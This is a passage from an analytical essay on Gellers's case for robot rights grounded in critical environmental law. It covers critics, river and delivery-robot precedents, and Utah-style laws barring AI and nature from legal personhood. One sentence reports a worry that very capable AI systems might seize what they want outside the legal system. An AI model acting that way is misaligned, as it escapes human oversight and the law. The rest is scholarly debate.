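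Gellers describes his position as a paradox because it shifts attention to the whole ecology while turning nature into one more subject. He adds that humans are ethically equal to everything else and yet exceptional, because only they can say so. He answers that a critical environmental ethic should acknowledge contradictions instead of retreating from them. This answer is honest, but it would excuse almost any contradiction.

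Gellers and Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos are closer on what humans should do than their vocabulary suggests. In 2013 Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos asked how people could take responsibility without taking the central position, and wanted to distinguish humans from the rest of the world without "divorcing" them from it. This is much the same as the "anthropic" half of the ethic. Gellers could probably have dropped the word "ecocentric" with little loss.

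The disagreement about individuals is harder to resolve. Gellers agrees that legal thinkers should talk about assemblages rather than agents, and says it makes no sense to extract individuals from them. But he then asks whether Fi-Do and Pat are each a person. A strict follower of the theory would start with the whole household: the woman, the robot, the charger, the electricity supply and perhaps the company that updates the software. If that assemblage were the legal person, the burglar would have stolen part of that person, and the robot would have no separate claim against its owner.

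Gellers leaves room for a robot to have rights of its own by also allowing rights for the "constituents of assemblages." Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos could accept this in principle, since he thinks lawyers have to make ruptures to deal with anything, and making Fi-Do a person would be one such rupture. But his theory gives no reason to make the cut around the robot alone rather than around the robot and its charger, so Gellers has to find the reason in the owner's affection or in social need.

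Gellers shares some of Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos's doubts about rights. He calls them a failed, human-centred instrument of a mostly Western legal order, but he thinks the Anthropocene creates an opening for other versions, based on national constitutions, Indigenous law or a new ecological law. His best reason for keeping rights is practical and comes from Indigenous campaigns. In 2018, for example, the White Earth band of Ojibwe gave legal rights to wild rice, a traditional staple, to protect it from industrial activity. In his view, such groups were translating their own ideas into a form that modern legal systems could recognise. This explains why people who care about wild rice would use rights even if they distrust them. The same reasoning would justify rights for robots only if there were a similar relationship to protect, which may be why both of his robot examples involve an owner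 who loves the machine.

Vulnerability raises the most basic problem, because Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos counts everything as vulnerable, a toaster as much as Fi-Do. Gellers sometimes uses the narrower notion, which requires some sense of potential harm. That might cover a robot dog that monitors its battery, but it might also cover a toaster that switches itself off when it overheats. Elsewhere he follows Grear in saying that vulnerabilities are uneven and that different beings experience them differently. This would help distinguish cases, although the most vulnerable party in the burglary story is surely the woman.

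Gellers makes a very similar objection to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who treats everything that matters morally as a form of information in an "infosphere". In a footnote, Gellers calls this "ontologically over-inclusive". He thinks it would create conflicts of interest that seem intuitively wrong, and would overlook the relations between recognisable things. Gellers's own ethic takes in every vulnerable body, so it needs some way to avoid the same charge. He can answer that the framework limits what is included, because people do not have the kind of relationship with their toasters that the woman has with Fi-Do. This is reasonable, but it depends on the relational approach that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had already developed for robots without drawing on environmental law.

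## Objections, replies and legislation, 2021 to 2026

Most of Gellers's critics address robot rights in general or the relational approach, and hardly any discuss critical environmental law. They also disagree about how to classify his theory. Kamil Mamak, who reviewed Gellers's book in 2021, lists it under environmental ethics in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, separately from the "relational turn" of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. Others count Gellers among the relationists, and their objections tend not to address the environmental half of his argument.

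### From "could" to "should"

Gellers defended the book in the comments under *Reading the ethicists*, a forum post reviewing journal articles on AI. He wrote that he had asked whether robots could have rights and whether they should. He thought the first was easy to answer, because some American laws already give delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. He also answered yes to the second, crediting the Anthropocene, new materialism and critical environmental law.

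Critical environmental law provides a reply to the objection that robots are manufactured, but it does not provide a reason to grant them rights.

The post's author also raised three doubts about robot rights in general. The first is that thinking about rights does not help anyone decide which machines to build. The second is that very capable AI systems might achieve their goals without using the legal system, which would make legal categories less useful. The third is that writers on the subject imagine machines that are too much like people.

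Gellers replied to the first point by saying that Bryson uses rights in just this way, to identify machines that nobody should build. On the second, he said that rights come with responsibilities, and that machines that seized what they wanted might make new human rights necessary. This barely answers the worry that such machines might ignore both rights and responsibilities. On the third, he called the search for mental properties a "dead end". He is less dismissive in the book, where mentality and autonomy are two of his six factors.

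### The river and the delivery robot

Thomas Basbøll, who blogs about academic writing, challenged the precedents themselves in *Robots, Rights, and Writers* (2022). He spent the summer of 2022 arguing with Gellers and Gunkel on Twitter about two 2017 laws that they often cited.

Basbøll discusses New Zealand's settlement with the Māori of the Whanganui River. The settlement act makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person and defines it as an "indivisible and living whole" that includes the river and all its physical and metaphysical elements. It also describes Te Awa Tupua as made up of many communities, and creates an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act as its "human face". Basbøll concludes that, in Western legal terms, this person is closer to a corporation tied to a place, and is not the watercourse on the map. The minister who negotiated the settlement called it no stranger than a family trust or a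 company. Basbøll thinks lawmakers could create a similar legal entity around a machine, but the algorithm itself would have no rights.

Gellers said on Twitter that he was disappointed with the scholarship. Basbøll then recommended three academic articles on the settlement, and admitted that they treated it as more novel than he did.

Basbøll's reading weakens Gellers's argument more than Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos's. A legal person composed of water, people and spirit looks much like an assemblage. It is a poor precedent for making a robot dog a legal person on its own, because the nearest equivalent would be the dog's whole household.

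The other law, Virginia's, gives a delivery robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Basbøll found in the rest of the section that every robot has an operator. The device must display a means of identifying its operator, the operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and anyone who uses the device to commit a crime is criminally liable. Virginia's code also mentions the rights and duties of bicycles, and nobody takes this to mean that a bicycle has rights apart from its rider.

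Gunkel had suggested analysing the law with the scheme of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, in which one party's right matches another party's duty. After some correspondence, he and Basbøll agreed that their dispute is about whom a driver wrongs by running over a delivery robot. Gunkel holds that the driver's duty is to the robot, and Basbøll that it is to the operator. Basbøll predicted that a judge would dismiss any suit brought on behalf of the robot instead of its owner. The insurance and liability rules make Basbøll's reading more natural, which weakens Gellers's claim that robots already have legal rights but does not affect the argument from critical environmental law.

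### Whether a river can hold rights

Basbøll later found a very similar account of the Whanganui in *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, by the legal philosopher Visa Kurki. Gellers (2025), in *Nature and the Law*, cites a 2022 article by Kurki for a more basic objection, that nature cannot qualify as a legal person.

Kurki rejects the assumption, common among lawyers, that anything can be a legal person if a legislature or court decides that it is. Lawyers who defend this view point out that the law already treats companies, which nobody can see or touch, as persons. Kurki replies that a legislature can change what people have to do, but scholars may still ask whether its statute describes the result correctly, much as an outsider can study a church's doctrines without believing them. Kurki argues that rivers cannot be legal persons because nobody can wrong them or hold them responsible, and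 they cannot exercise legal powers. On this account, New Zealand created something like a foundation or trust.

Kurki does not conclude that such laws are bad. They can protect the environment and show respect for Māori beliefs. Courts have also long used fictions to reach just results, as when an English court treated Minorca as part of London so that a wrongfully imprisoned man could sue.

This objection targets the environmental precedent. If the Ganges was never really a legal person, it cannot show that a robot could become one. But Kurki's test does not obviously exclude machines. A machine that could make contracts or be held liable for its debts might pass the test, which every river fails, though the argument for its personhood would then not rest on the precedent of rivers.

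Gellers notes in the 2025 paper that Ecuador gives nature rights without first declaring it a person, and that this is the more common arrangement. In the data he uses, 260 approved measures grant nature rights and 47 grant it personhood. He accepts that theorists still dispute whether rights without personhood make sense. Gellers cannot refute Kurki with these numbers, because Kurki knows that governments pass such laws and is asking what they amount to. Gellers could more safely reply that he needs only the practical result, and that if a river can have a guardian, a budget and access to the courts through a fiction, a robot can too. He would then have to give up any suggestion that the river rulings recognised something owed to the river itself.

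### Companies and human welfare

Some people find the subject of robot rights offensive. Sohail Inayatullah, who wrote an early essay on it with Phil McNally in 1988, later recalled that Pakistani colleagues mocked him for worrying about robots when they themselves had neither human nor economic rights, according to *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021).

Birhane and van Dijk (2020) develop the complaint in *Robot Rights?*, calling debates in robot ethics "First World philosophical musings" at best. They would rather discuss biased machines, exploited workers and the loss of privacy, which harm the least privileged most. They also hold, in the abstract, that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights. In their view, a robot mediates between people, so whatever it does is part of what some people do to others.

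Birhane and van Dijk then wrote *Debunking Robot Rights* with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. They argue that robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which in their view have damaged American elections and the rights of workers and consumers. They also say that talk of robot rights acts as a "smoke screen" while real AI systems contribute to surveillance and speed up environmental destruction.

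None of this is aimed at Gellers in particular, but the comparison with corporations suits his argument badly. A river has no manufacturer, so nobody's product gains legal protection when a court appoints guardians for one. Most robots belong to someone who wants to sell more of them, and a company whose robot injured a pedestrian would have a strong incentive to argue that the robot should pay. Gellers's remark that rights bring responsibilities doesn't help here, since such a company would want to move responsibility onto the robot.

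There are two decent replies. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, disagrees with Gellers's position but rejects the idea that researchers must all work on whatever problem the critics think most urgent. Environmental ethicists have had to answer the same complaint. The other reply accepts most of the objection and comes from Gellers's own test. If personhood depends on what society needs, then harm to workers and consumers counts against granting it, and a court could refuse personhood to a warehouse robot for the same reasons that Birhane and van Dijk give.

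The charge that machines destroy the environment is more awkward for Gellers than for Gunkel, because Gellers wants to bring machines into the moral community as part of the environment. He therefore has to say what follows when they damage the rest of it.

### Whose relationships count

Sætra names Gellers, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel among the relationists, and questions their claim to have moved beyond anthropocentrism. He distinguishes two versions. Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that only humans matter morally, or matter far more than anything else. Axiological anthropocentrism allows other things to matter, but only because humans value them. Sætra thinks relationists avoid the first but fall into the second, because in their account a robot's status depends on how people perceive and treat it, regardless of what happens inside it.

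Sætra also argues that relationists rely on properties after all, because people respond to a robot's voice, face and movements. If moral status depends on the bond between one person and one Paro, a robotic seal, nobody owes anything to the other Paros. If it depends on whether people *could* bond with a Paro, all Paros have moral status, but the capacity to attract people is itself a property. His third objection is that people grow attached to almost anything, including a child's security blanket and, in the film *Cast Away*, a volleyball, and the theory does not specify who decides which attachments count.

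Sætra acknowledges that his objection only partly applies to Gellers, who had already written that relationists might go too far in abandoning properties and whose framework combines relations and properties. Sætra replies that anyone who accepts this has to stop claiming the advantages of doing without properties. That seems right, and in his comments on the forum Gellers tries to keep both properties and those advantages.

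Gellers has a more interesting reply on anthropocentrism. Coeckelbergh wrote of an entity's properties as they appear "to us", and Gellers takes "us" to include nonhumans. Critical environmental law might help here, since it gives human observers no central place. But nobody has explained how to find out how a robot appears to a heron, or how much weight the heron's view should have against that of the robot's owner. In the story of Fi-Do, only the elderly woman's view matters much.

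Sætra addresses the environmental argument only in passing, writing that Naess's deep ecology covers living and non-living nature but that artificial life has no obvious function in it. He also sets legal status aside, and accepts that a state could treat robots somewhat like limited companies if this were useful. His objections therefore do not refute Gellers's legal conclusion.

Vincent Müller is harsher in *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), calling the relational proposals "ultimately unmotivated" and their consequences highly problematic.

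The legal scholar Raffael Fasel gave the talk *Robot rights without human frights* (2023), with Gellers as the invited respondent. Fasel argued that granting robots rights for their individual capacities and interests could undermine human equality, since humans differ in these too, and the most vulnerable would have the most to lose. He would instead give rights to groups of similar robots, which he calls "quasi-species". Fi-Do and an identical robot in a warehouse would then have the same rights, whether or not anyone loved them. Gellers's framework calls for judging each case in its setting, and could easily lead to the two robots being treated differently. Fasel's rule is more predictable, but a lawmaker would still need a reason to give the group any rights at all.

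### Borrowed kinship

Gellers's ethic draws on Indigenous ideas of kinship. In the 2025 paper he cites Mihnea Tănăsescu's *Rights of Nature, Legal Personality, and Indigenous Philosophies* (2020) for the charge that the rights of nature movement distorts such ideas to fit Western institutions. In response, he cites scholars who found that Indigenous thought shaped rights of nature laws from the start. Other critics would rather give power directly to First Nations peoples than give rights to the land.

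These criticisms are about nature, but they apply with more force to robots. The White Earth Ojibwe translated their own relationship with wild rice into legal terms when they gave it rights, whereas an academic who extends kinship to robots is translating somebody else's relationship.

Some traditions do accommodate machines. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, mentions a Japanese techno-animism, inspired by Shinto, that does not separate matter from spirit. She also describes owners who held funerals for AIBO robot dogs after the manufacturer stopped making spare parts. In some sub-Saharan African thought, another of her examples, rivers belong to a "web of life" and deserve moral consideration because other lives depend on them, a condition most robots do not meet. Other African philosophers hold that personhood is achieved through relationships, and some of them would allow robots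 to achieve it. It therefore matters which tradition Gellers borrows from, and for what purpose.

### The exchange with Puzio

Anna Puzio's main objection is that robot ethicists begin with a separate human and a separate robot, and only then ask whether the two can be friends. She argues that humans already perceive and act together with animals and machines, so ideas such as autonomy and responsibility should include nonhumans from the beginning. She calls this approach "eco-relational", taking "eco" from the Greek word for house, and avoids "environment" because it implies that humans are at the center and everything else surrounds them. Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos had made almost the same objection to the word in 2011.

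In *Not Ecological Enough*, Gellers (2024) objected that Puzio, though an ally, had started from ethical concepts when she needed an ethical system, had misrepresented earlier relational work, and had not gone far enough. In his view, machines should receive moral consideration because of their place in the larger environment and their importance to it.

This is a different test from the one that supported Fi-Do. A robot that tends a coral reef would do well on it, while a companion robot in a flat would do badly, however much its owner loved it. "Importance" also needs explaining, because a data centre that drains a river is important to the river, but presumably not in a way that should give the data centre moral standing.

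Puzio (2024) replied to Gellers in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics* that she had wanted to criticise robot ethics from within, and that starting from deep ecology or new materialism would have imported their assumptions. Gellers had also accused her of overlooking disagreements within environmental ethics and Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of community. She answered that she knew about these disagreements and had chosen the positions relevant to her argument. She agreed that robot ethics should be ecologically sound, but thought that working out how to achieve this was harder than demanding it.

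She then made the same point against Gellers's book, which she called a step in the right direction but "very vague". She could not see how anyone would put into practice a framework that weighs both properties and relationships, and noted that a 2022 review by Beaumier had raised the same concern. The difficulty arises because Gellers offered his framework as a menu, while a judge ruling on a robot needs to know what to do when the factors conflict.

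Gellers's 2025 paper is mostly about nature. In it, Gellers lists critical environmental law among the predecessors of a new "Law and Nature" programme and says that environmental law has failed to prevent harm. The paper also uses broader evidence than the four successful cases in the book. Its 2022 data cover 47 successful attempts to make natural entities persons, 12 that were rejected and 3 that were overturned. Gellers also imagines a role for machines that would not require giving them rights. Animal trackers and machine learning would follow the migration routes of birds, so that the birds' movements could represent nature's interests in human institutions.

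### Laws against both kinds of personhood

While philosophers debated whether rivers and robots belong together, some American legislators passed laws excluding both AI and parts of the environment from legal personhood. Idaho did this in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, has a longer list of exclusions. It bars state and local bodies, including courts, from treating AI, animals, plants, lakes, rivers, land, inanimate objects in general, the weather or the planets as legal persons.

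The bill was a response to environmental campaigns. Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* reported that activists wanted a law recognising the Great Salt Lake's right to exist. Its sponsor, a legislator named Brooks, complained that attorneys and environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. In KSL's *What is a person?*, he said there were other ways to preserve such things, and it was wrong to treat them as "actually a human person". The House passed the bill 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, according to *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

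The law goes further than his explanation. Utah Code defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so a court may not give a lake even the limited status of a company. The ban on inanimate objects would presumably cover a consecrated idol too. Yet the list does not mention corporations, as the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animal rights, pointed out. The group has since sued to have the law declared unconstitutional, arguing that legislators were trying to dictate legal conclusions to judges, contrary to the way the common law develops. *HB 721*, a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives' 2025 session, contained nearly the same list.

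Debele, writing for the campaign group Earth Law Center in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the Utah bill with measures in Florida, Ohio and Idaho that stopped local governments from passing rights of nature laws. The campaign for these laws began in small towns, with ordinances such as Tamaqua's in 2006, so state governments can reverse its gains. The Utah bill also covers AI.

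These laws partly support Gellers, because they treat personhood as something lawmakers may give or withhold and do not distinguish between natural and artificial candidates. They are harder to fit with his claim that personhood follows society's needs. In Uttarakhand, judges found a need because officials had failed to protect the Ganges. In Utah, elected legislators took the question away from judges before any court had ruled in favour of a lake or a machine. If the Indian rulings show that society needed new legal persons and the Utah law shows that it did not, then "need" just means whatever those in power decided.

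To avoid this, Gellers would have to define need independently of the outcome, for example by the danger to an ecosystem. The Great Salt Lake might then be a case where the need existed but the legislature refused to meet it. Need would be harder to show for robots, since Gellers himself regards their case as less urgent.
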